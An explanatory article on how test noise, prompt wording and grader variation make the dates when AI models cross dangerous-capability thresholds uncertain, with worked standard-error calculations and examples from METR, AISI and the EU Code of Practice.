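# How test noise limits the precision of dates for AI capability thresholds

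## What a threshold crossing date is and why test noise blurs it

A threshold crossing date is the date when AI models first reach a chosen score on a test of some dangerous capability, such as attacking a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers, government institutes and forecasters use these dates to plan safeguards. The tests are small, and the same model often scores differently on a second try, so any such date has a margin of error.

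Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a 100-question test as the dangerous level. Its previous model scored 48%, and its new model, released four months later, scored 52%. Taken at face value, these scores put the crossing at the new model's release date, but both are uncertain enough that the older model may already have crossed the threshold, or that neither model has.

### Scores, items and errors

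The 100 questions are a hazard test set, a fixed collection of tasks for measuring a dangerous capability. Each question or task is an item. A family is a group of items so similar that a model's results on them rise and fall together, such as ten break-in exercises that all depend on the same kind of password flaw. A run is one attempt by a model at one item. The threshold is the score at which the test's users conclude that a model has the capability.

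A model's true score is the score it would get with unlimited measurement. Strictly, the crossing date is the release date of the first model whose true score is at or above the threshold. If a forecaster draws a trend line through the scores of successive models, the crossing date is the date when the line reaches the threshold.

A tester can't observe the true score but can calculate the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For 100 items, one run each and a score near one half, the standard error is about 5 points if the items can be treated as a random sample from a larger pool of similar items. A 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors to either side of the measured score, here from about 42% to 62%. Across many tests, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true score.

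The 50% threshold lies well inside that interval. A model with a true score of 48% would score 52% or higher about one time in four. The older model's interval runs from about 38% to 58%, so that model may have crossed the threshold first. If the best models gain 20 points a year, a standard error of 5 points equals three months of progress.

Part of the error is item-sampling error, because the model would have scored a little higher or lower on another 100 questions of the same kind. Another part is run-to-run variance, because the model may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. The 5 points cover both but exclude setup variation, meaning differences in score caused by the prompt, tools, computing environment or grader.

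### Thresholds in hours: the time horizon

Some thresholds are task lengths instead of percentages. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by testing advanced models, mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

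To measure one, METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it lacks reliable times and relies on estimates. It then gives the model six runs at each task. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

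p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%. With b = 0.7, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about half an hour.

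METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does such work every day. That shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. An error that affects all models because they face the same items is called a shared error. It doesn't change the models' order, but it does change the date at which any of them passes a fixed number of hours. Horizons can also change without new runs, as when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026 that had affected its figures.

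METR labels time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a developer with a threshold of 40 hours could not use them to date the crossing. METR also does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks and could change substantially if a few of them were broken.

### Presence, proof and forecast

People who ask when models became able to do something may mean any of three dates. The date of presence is when a model with the capability was first released. This is the crossing date as defined above, though the developer has the model in-house somewhat earlier. The date of proof is when a tester has measured the model well enough to establish the crossing. The forecast date is when a projection, usually made in advance, places the crossing.

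Proof that a model has a capability tends to come after the capability itself, if only because testing takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it does not evaluate every model. Its record, last updated in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a time horizon.

The lag grows when testers don't yet know how to get the best performance from a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe such a case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With better tools from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If the threshold had been 50%, the date of presence would have been GPT-4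 Turbo's release, but the date of proof would not have come until Project Naptime.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can put a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. By that reasoning, a pass shows that the model had the capability by the day of the test, while a fail is poor evidence that it lacked it. This is sound when a model has plainly completed a task, but weaker when it scores two points over a threshold, which can happen by luck alone.

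They are even more doubtful about forecasts. Developers hope to see a milder "precursor" skill some time before the dangerous one, but Barnett and Thiergart object that the two may arrive together, or that a breakthrough may change the expected order. METR's results give some reason for more confidence. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted its time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But a regular trend on one suite of software tasks is weak evidence about when a particular dangerous skill will arrive, and the noise in each past score affects the fitted curve.

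### Who needs the dates

Developers need crossing dates first to follow their own rules. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. Some frameworks list the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model reaches such a capability, while others call for a second assessment, of the risk that remains after safeguards. In both cases the crossing date is a deadline, and a developer that places it three months late goes three months without the protection it promised.

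The dates are now part of how the European Union implements its AI Act. The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and says its safety chapter concerns only a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* provides the chapter's text online, with a statement in which the people who led the drafting put the number of such providers at about 5 to 15.

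Signatories to the Code commit to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The Code therefore allows an imprecise date and doesn't specify how imprecise it may be. Its glossary lists large enough samples, statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions as ways to show that a result is sound, but gives no figures for any of them.

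Two other provisions of the Code are relevant to the 52% case. Signatories apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin has to allow for weaknesses in the testing. A developer that set the margin at one standard error would deliberately act somewhat early, at 45%. The Code also lightens the duties for a model that scores no higher than an older, accepted model on the relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", which is hard to show on a 100-item test with one run per item.

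The Commission's taskforce of signatories has since considered whether to combine different companies' forecasts into one view for the industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a news item from a digital-policy project. Combining them would help only if the companies were dating the same event. For biological risk, they may well not be. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from a research centre on AI governance, finds that the tests are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

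METR (2025) has drafted an example framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on California's transparency law, SB-53. It has a section for current forecasts and another for safety margins.

### A score on this test, or ability on tasks of this kind

How much error a crossing date has depends on what the threshold means, and "50% on the hazard test" can mean two things.

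The threshold can mean a score on exactly these 100 items. On this exact-test reading, the choice of items adds no error. If the setup stays fixed, only run-to-run variance remains, and a tester can make that as small as desired by running the model more times. The threshold can also mean ability on all tasks of this kind, with the 100 items as a sample of them. On this ability reading, item-sampling error also counts, and extra runs don't reduce it because they don't add items to the sample.

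METR found that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If the 100-item test split the same way, and the model had an even chance on every item in the inconsistent third, one pass through the test would have a run-to-run error of about 3 points, and the average of six passes would have an error of a little over 1 point. With 25 passes, an average of 52% would be more than three standard errors above the threshold, which would be enough to establish a crossing on the exact-test reading.

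If the threshold refers to the model's ability, the crossing date would still be uncertain. In this example, about 4 points of item-sampling error remain however many times the model repeats the test. At 20 points a year, that equals between two and three months. The noise floor is the spread in the crossing date that remains with unlimited runs on the same items.

The exact-test reading has advantages for a regulator. Two laboratories using the same items and setup can check each other's results, and a company cannot blame its result on an unlucky choice of questions. This reading also suits the Code's comparison of a new model with an older one on the same benchmark. Its weakness is that nobody is worried about these 100 items as such. The developers' frameworks are concerned with capabilities such as the Frontier Model Forum's example of significantly helping people with basic technical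 backgrounds to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise places the threshold at the point where a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ability reading is closer to both descriptions than the exact-test reading is.

Even when a score is read as a measure of ability, it does not establish how much harm a model could do in the real world. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, one can predict a similar result on other questions from that set, but attackers do not draw their tasks from a standard set. A standard error covers the uncertainty in generalizing from these questions to others like them. No comparable calculation exists for generalizing from such questions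 to actual harm, so a developer has to argue for that step from knowledge of the threat.

### How large the tests are

Under the ability reading, the number of test items matters a great deal, and it is often small. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, in use since January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR says a full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which is evidently a round figure, since six runs of each task would make 1,368. The table compares the suite with the worked example and with a laboratory trial that CSIS mentions, where the sample is made up of people instead of test items.

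| Test | Size | Runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 items | 1 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 228 tasks | 6 |
| Wet-lab trial of mid-2025 models | 153 participants | does not apply |

A suite of two hundred tasks in forty families gives less information than one of two hundred unrelated tasks, because a model that is good at one family will pass most of the tasks in it. In the wet-lab trial, access to a model had no significant effect on whether the 153 participants completed a multistage task. The effect could be zero, or too small for a trial of that size to detect.

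## Measuring how much a score varies with the items and the runs

To work out a standard error, a tester needs the result of every run on every item, because the overall percentage hides which items the model solved reliably and which it solved by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out a procedure that later work on test noise builds on. It has four steps:

1. Run the model K times on each of the n items.
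2. Average the K results for each item. An item that the model solved in three of four runs gets 0.75.
3. Average the n item averages to get the score.
4. Take the standard deviation of the n item averages and divide it by the square root of n.

In symbols, with sᵢ for the average on item i and s̄ for the score:

SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

Skipping the second step is a common mistake. With 100 items, ten runs each and a score of 50%, a tester who treats the 1,000 results as independent gets a standard error of 1.6 points. If the model always solves half the items and never solves the other half, the correct standard error is 5.0 points, because repeating an item adds nothing to the sample of items. Miller warns against pooling for this reason. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the pooled formula for its confidence intervals, although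 elsewhere it averages within items and cites Miller's warning.

### The two parts of the error

Miller splits the result of a run into two parts, s = x + ε. For a pass/fail item, x is the model's chance of solving that item, and ε is the luck of the particular run. Averaging K runs leaves x alone and divides the variance of ε by K. The luck averages to zero on every item, however hard the item is, so the two variances simply add. Averaging over n independently drawn items then divides the sum by n:

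Var(score) = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

Var(x) is the variance between items, which produces the item-sampling error. E[σ²] is the average run-to-run variance, and for a pass/fail item σ² equals x(1 − x). More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

In Miller's worked example, the items' chances of success, x, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. The variance between items is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the average run-to-run variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one run per item, these add up to 1/4, which gives a standard error of 5.0 points on 100 items. With unlimited runs, only the 1/12 remains, and the standard error is 2.9 points. Compared with one run per item, two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

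The benefit of extra runs depends on how the chance of success varies across items. The table gives the standard error, in points, for five models that all score 50% on 100 independent items. In the third row, the model almost always passes or almost always fails most items. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a distribution of this family, Beta(p, 1 − p) for a model with score p, fits real results well. The fourth row is based on METR's observation about GPT-5.

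| Chance of success on the items | 1 run | 4 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every item | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Beta(½, ½), mostly near 0 or 100% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| A third always, a third never, a third at 50% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Half always, half never | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first column is the same throughout because, for pass/fail items, the two variances always add up to p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at a score of 50%. One run per item is therefore enough to estimate the total error, but a tester needs at least two runs per item to estimate how much of that error more runs would remove.

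The tester can use those runs to estimate the two parts separately. For each item, the run-to-run variance is the sum of the squared deviations from the item's average, divided by K − 1. Averaging these variances over all items gives an estimate of E[σ²]. The item averages still contain some run-to-run noise, so the tester estimates Var(x) by subtracting E[σ²]/K from the variance of those averages.

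These corrections matter when K is small. Wang drew five answers to each question in MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and estimated how much the questions contributed to the difference between two models. Without the correction, the estimate was typically off by 70%. The error was just as large with 2,000 questions, because adding questions does not remove a bias that is present in each one.

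Some testers measure run-to-run noise more simply, by repeating the whole test several times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores. This method is valid, but it is less precise than comparing runs item by item because it uses only the totals and ignores how the score on each item varies. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, Wang found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the item-by-item estimate.

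### How unstable real models are

In the largest repeated-run study considered here, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub with automated tests to check the solutions. The study combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and feed back the results) and two sampling temperatures, which made twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on every problem, for 60,000 attempts in total.

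Across ten runs of the same configuration, with the model, prompt and tools unchanged, the best and worst total scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. DeepSWE-Preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, for example, averaged 34.4% but scored anywhere from 31.6% to 37.0%. A developer who ran this configuration once before a small change and once after it could easily have reported a three-point gain even if the change had no effect.

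These figures cover only run-to-run noise, because every run used the same 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-Preview, the formula for the total error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.1 points for a single pass. The observed run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points. Since the two sources of error add as squares, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.5 points too. On a test of 100 tasks with the same mix of difficulty, the run-to-run standard deviations would be √5 times as large, between 1.6 and 4.0 points.

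Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend how many runs to use, such as nine per agent to detect a two-point improvement. Nine runs are enough to show that one agent is better by that much on these 500 tasks, but the calculation leaves out the error from the choice of tasks.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined which items gave different results from run to run. Most of them work for Explyt, a company that sells a coding agent, and they built the test partly to check their own product. The test has 16 programming scenarios, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude, which makes 32 items. They ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each item. It passed the automated checks all five times on 15 items, failed all five times on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

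The run-to-run variance is somewhat concentrated, with about two thirds of it coming from the nine items that GLM-5.1 passed two or three times out of five. Podivilov and colleagues describe the variance as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", but that set is half the test. They chose GLM-5.1 because they expected a mid-range model to be erratic, so other models may be steadier.

Their counts are enough for the whole calculation. The pass rate was 72.5%. The average run-to-run variance is 0.128 and the variance between items is 0.074, so runs account for a little over 60% of the total. The standard error is 8.0 points with one run per item, 5.6 points with the five runs they made, and 4.8 points with unlimited runs. These standard errors are probably too low, because each scenario appears twice and the two versions are unlikely to be independent.

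Bjarnason and colleagues report how often their agents solved a task at least once in five attempts and how often they solved it all five times, so readers can compare the two studies.

| Model and test | Never in 5 attempts | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview, SWE-bench Verified | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 3% | 50% | 47% |

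Between a quarter and a half of the items were unstable, which is far too many for a tester to set aside as oddities.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran most models 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. Unlimited runs per question would multiply the error of a single run by the square root of this share. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with a share of 0.30, so unlimited runs would cut its error almost in half. GPT-5 scored 44.2% on the same level with a share of 0.63, so its error would shrink by only a fifth.

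Those two shares are rough, since the hardest level has just 26 questions and the run-to-run part includes some technical failures, because runs that took longer than two minutes counted as wrong answers. But the shares fit Wang's finding that the success rates of better models lie closer to 0 or 100%. If that continues, repeated runs will remove less of the error for newer models than they did for older ones.

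### Why lowering the temperature is no remedy

A tester might try to remove run-to-run noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next token (a word or part of a word). At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token and so give the same answer every time.

Miller uses a true/false test to show why setting the temperature to zero doesn't help. Suppose again that the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gets an item right if its chance was above one half and always wrong if it was below. This removes the run-to-run variance but raises the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 items, the standard error is then 5.0 points however many runs the tester makes, compared with 2.9 for unlimited runs at the normal temperature.

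The change can also shift the score. If the chances run evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero, so a model could pass a 70% threshold because of the setting. Real models' scores can also fall at zero. On the simpler of Bjarnason and colleagues' two scaffolds, DeepSWE-Preview scored 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero.

Wang measured both kinds of noise in comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Item noise was larger than run-to-run noise at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

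Even at temperature zero, repeated runs can differ. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts at the same task at temperature zero in which the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The model then searched a single file in the first attempt and a whole directory in the second. It put its change in the wrong place and failed in the first attempt, but succeeded in the second.

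Across the configurations tested, the standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature zero and was sometimes higher. The increases are less certain, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, but noise clearly persists at temperature zero.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, a tester can remove run-to-run noise without changing the model's behaviour. The tester scores the item as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which equals the average score over an unlimited number of runs. Miller recommends this where possible. It does not work when the model reasons at length before it answers, or for tasks such as breaking into a network.

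### Items that come in families

All the formulas so far assume that the items are independent, which items of the same family are not. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for such items:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same family. When a model does well on all the items in one family and badly on all the items in another, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. When results within families are unrelated, the products cancel out and the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

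Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.1 times on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

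Hazard test sets are much smaller, so the loss matters more. For example, a test might have 100 items in 20 families of five, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between items in the same family. The correlation triples the between-item part of the score's variance (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3), which raises the standard error with unlimited runs from 2.9 to 5.0 points. Repeating runs still reduces the run-to-run part as much as before, because runs are independent even within a family, but that part is now a smaller share of the total variance.

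The calculation depends on the tester knowing which items belong together. Questions about the same passage obviously do, but for cyber or biology tasks someone has to judge which ones draw on the same skill. A tester who misses a connection will report too small an error.

### Two models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, a tester can do better than compare their two scores. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item, and then calculating the standard error of the differences, removes much of the effect of item difficulty, because an item that is hard for both models lowers both results. The size of the gain depends on the correlation r between the two models' results across items:

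SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

Suppose both models have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. With unlimited runs on 100 items, pairing reduces the error of the difference from 4.1 points to 2.9. Miller says pairing cuts the variance by one third in this case, but his own formula halves it. With one run per item, pairing helps much less, reducing the error from 7.1 points to 6.5, because the luck in one model's run is independent of the luck in the other's.

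Pairing and repeated runs therefore reduce the standard error most when used together. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 6 points with neither method, 4 points with one, and 1 to 2 points with both.

Wang then measured which kind of noise is larger, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. He calls run-to-run noise "prediction noise" and item-sampling noise "data noise". Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons at ordinary temperatures. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, and about a sixth of it when the comparison was between versions of one model during its training.

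Run-to-run noise dominates the error in Wang's comparisons because subtracting the scores removes most of the item noise. It does not dominate the error in a single model's score, where his Beta curve implies an even split between the two kinds of noise. This agrees with the estimate for DeepSWE-Preview above. Correcting for families of items, which Wang did not do, would raise the estimate of item noise.

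A crossing date depends mainly on a single model's score. The threshold is a fixed number with no item results to subtract, so pairing, which compares two models item by item, can't correct for the choice of items. If the 100 items happen to be easier than most of their kind, both the old model and the new one will look closer to the threshold than they are. Pairing is useful for the narrower question of whether the new model is better than the old one, which a developer has to answer to claim the lighter duties in the EU's Code of Practice.

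Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one run per item, the paired error is about as large as the error of a single score. For the two models that scored 48% and 52% on 100 items, that error is about 5 points, which is larger than the 4-point difference between them.

Wang also criticizes error bars that cover only run-to-run noise, and cites the ones for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work in a command line. These are correct on the exact-test reading of a threshold, where only these items count. They are too short on the ability reading, and readers can't tell what noise the error bars cover unless the tester says so.

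### Small tests and scores near 0 or 100%

The 95% interval of two standard errors on either side of a score assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a bell curve around the true score. This assumption is called the normal approximation, and the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies it for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well it works in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each score with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the true score.

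With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which a tester gets by resampling the observed results many times, were also too narrow.

The approximation is least accurate near the ends of the scale. If a model fails every item, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%. On a 100-item test, a model with a true score of 2% will fail every item about 13% of the time, and the tester would then report a score of 0% with no uncertainty. This matters for thresholds that developers set low to get an early warning.

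Suppose the threshold is 5% and the model solves 2 of 100 items. The normal approximation gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, which is impossible at one end and falsely reassuring at the other. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured score and z is 1.96 for 95%:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 2 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%, so the model may already be over the threshold. A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same range. It assumes that, before testing, every true score is equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the true score then has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

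The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals hardly matters near the middle of the scale. For 52 successes in 100, the normal interval runs from 42.2% to 61.8% and the Wilson interval from 42.3% to 61.5%. For a developer with a threshold of 50% on 100 items, overlooking families of related items is a greater risk than using the normal approximation.

Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals assume independent items with one run each. For small tests with families of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard errors were also too small, and that only a Bayesian model that included the families had the right coverage at every size they tried. In that model, each family has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the true score. The model also suits repeated runs, with each item treated as a family and its runs as the questions in that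 family. Miller's split of the variance still holds, because the criticism applies only to the last step, from a standard error to an interval.

### One network, ten attempts

Some of the most closely watched results in cybersecurity come from tests with very few items. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

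The exact 95% intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the first result and from about 26% to 88% for the second. These intervals overlap so much that the apparent doubling could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more of the nine almost one time in five. AISI does have other evidence of improvement. The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

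Both intervals describe the success rate on this one network. In Miller's notation, n is 1 and K is 10. The variance between items can't be estimated from a single item, because the formula divides by n − 1. Including the second network raises n only to 2, which is hardly better. The two networks also share features that limit what they represent, since AISI describes both as small and undefended, with the attacker already having initial access. A model that succeeds six times in ten on "The Last Ones" might succeed nearly always or almost never on another company's network, and a hundred more attempts at "The Last Ones" would not narrow that range.

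A single success is still informative when guessing could not have produced it. Wang makes this point about unsolved mathematical problems, where one solution is enough to impress, and a 32-step takeover is similar. If the threshold is one complete takeover of this network, Mythos Preview crossed it with its first success. The recorded date then depends on how many times testers run each model. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If testers stopped after those ten failures, they would record the crossing only when a later model succeeded.

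## Measuring how much a score varies with the prompt, the tools and the grader

The standard errors calculated so far apply to a single setup. To measure variation between setups, a tester has to change the prompt, the tools or the grader and see how much the score differs.

The usual method is a crossed design, in which the model attempts every item under every combination of prompt wording and tool setup. With 100 items, three wordings, two tool setups and two runs of each combination, this takes 1,200 runs. Adding graders requires no new runs, because they can mark the same transcripts.

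Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of the resulting average. For n items, V wordings, M graders and K runs of each combination, and without its terms for temperature, it is:

Var(score) = σ²(i)/n + σ²(p)/V + σ²(g)/M + σ²(ip)/nV + σ²(ig)/nM + σ²(pg)/VM + σ²(e)/nVM + σ²(r)/nVMK

The letters i, p and g stand for items, prompts and graders, and a pair of letters stands for an interaction. For example, σ²(ig) is large if some graders are unusually harsh on particular items. The term σ²(e) collects more complicated interactions, and σ²(r) is the run-to-run variance. For agents, Messing counts each scaffold as a different prompt.

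The terms σ²(p)/V, σ²(g)/M and σ²(pg)/VM do not contain n, so adding items leaves them unchanged. Suppose that prompt wording shifts the score with a standard deviation of 3 points, equally on all items, and that the items' chances of success range evenly from 0 to 100%. With one wording and one run per item, the standard error on 100 items is then 5.8 points, compared with 5.0 if wording had no effect. On 10,000 items it is still 3.0 points, nearly all of it from the wording. Four runs per item with the same wording reduce the error on 100 items to 4.6 points, while the same number of runs split evenly across four wordings reduces it to 3.8.

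### Separating the wording from luck

A tester who tries each wording only once will overestimate how much wording affects the score. On the same 100-item test, the total score has a standard deviation of 4.1 points from run-to-run noise alone. If the tester tried twelve wordings once each and wording made no difference, the best and worst scores would typically be about 13 points apart.

As with items, the correction is to run each combination at least twice and subtract the part caused by run-to-run variation from the variance between wordings. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) worked out this correction for models that grade pairs of answers. With V wordings, two presentation orders and K runs of each combination, the uncorrected estimate of the wording effect is too high by (V − 1)/(2VK) times the chance that two runs of the same combination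 disagree.

A test of the correction used one grader, a Qwen model, and gave it identical prompts under different labels, so the wording effect on the index should have been zero. With two runs per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. In a comparison of two graders, the correction reversed which one appeared more sensitive to wording.

Feng and colleagues give another reason not to rely on temperature zero. When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, disagreement between runs almost vanished, but the corrected wording effect rose nearly fivefold. If a grader picks answer A 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another at temperature 1, then at temperature 0 it will always pick A under the first wording and never under the second.

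Caching can make repeated gradings useless for measuring how much a grader varies. Anand (2026) found in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that 99.8% of repeated gradings initially came back as exact copies, because the server had stored the first response and sent it again. A tester who missed this would have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent.

### Which sources were largest

Messing applied the formula to AILuminate, a safety test from the industry body MLCommons, which funded the work. Three models graded 141 responses from four other models as safe or unsafe. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between the responses themselves contributed 20.8%. The wording of the graders' instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but differences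 in how graders reacted to the wordings contributed 12.4%.

The results were very different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no grader because it has an answer key. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy across four prompt wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

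A cyber test in which a program checks whether the model broke in resembles MMLU in this respect, while a biology test with written answers graded by a model resembles AILuminate. The exact shares will differ on these tests. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot on the actual test, but its estimates will be rough. With only three graders, the 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

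### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

The low share for prompts on MMLU would have surprised many researchers a few years earlier. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after "Answer", and tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points.

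The gap between the best and worst scores across ten formats is about three times the standard deviation, so a median gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. The choice of format could still change which model scored higher. If LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under another format.

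Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from crude marking. They tested seven models with twelve wordings of each prompt and marked the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions, which Sclar and colleagues also used for their main results, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. Marked this way, the open-weight model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the full answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

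The rankings also became steadier. Among the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between prompt wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave scores as stable as those from a model grader.

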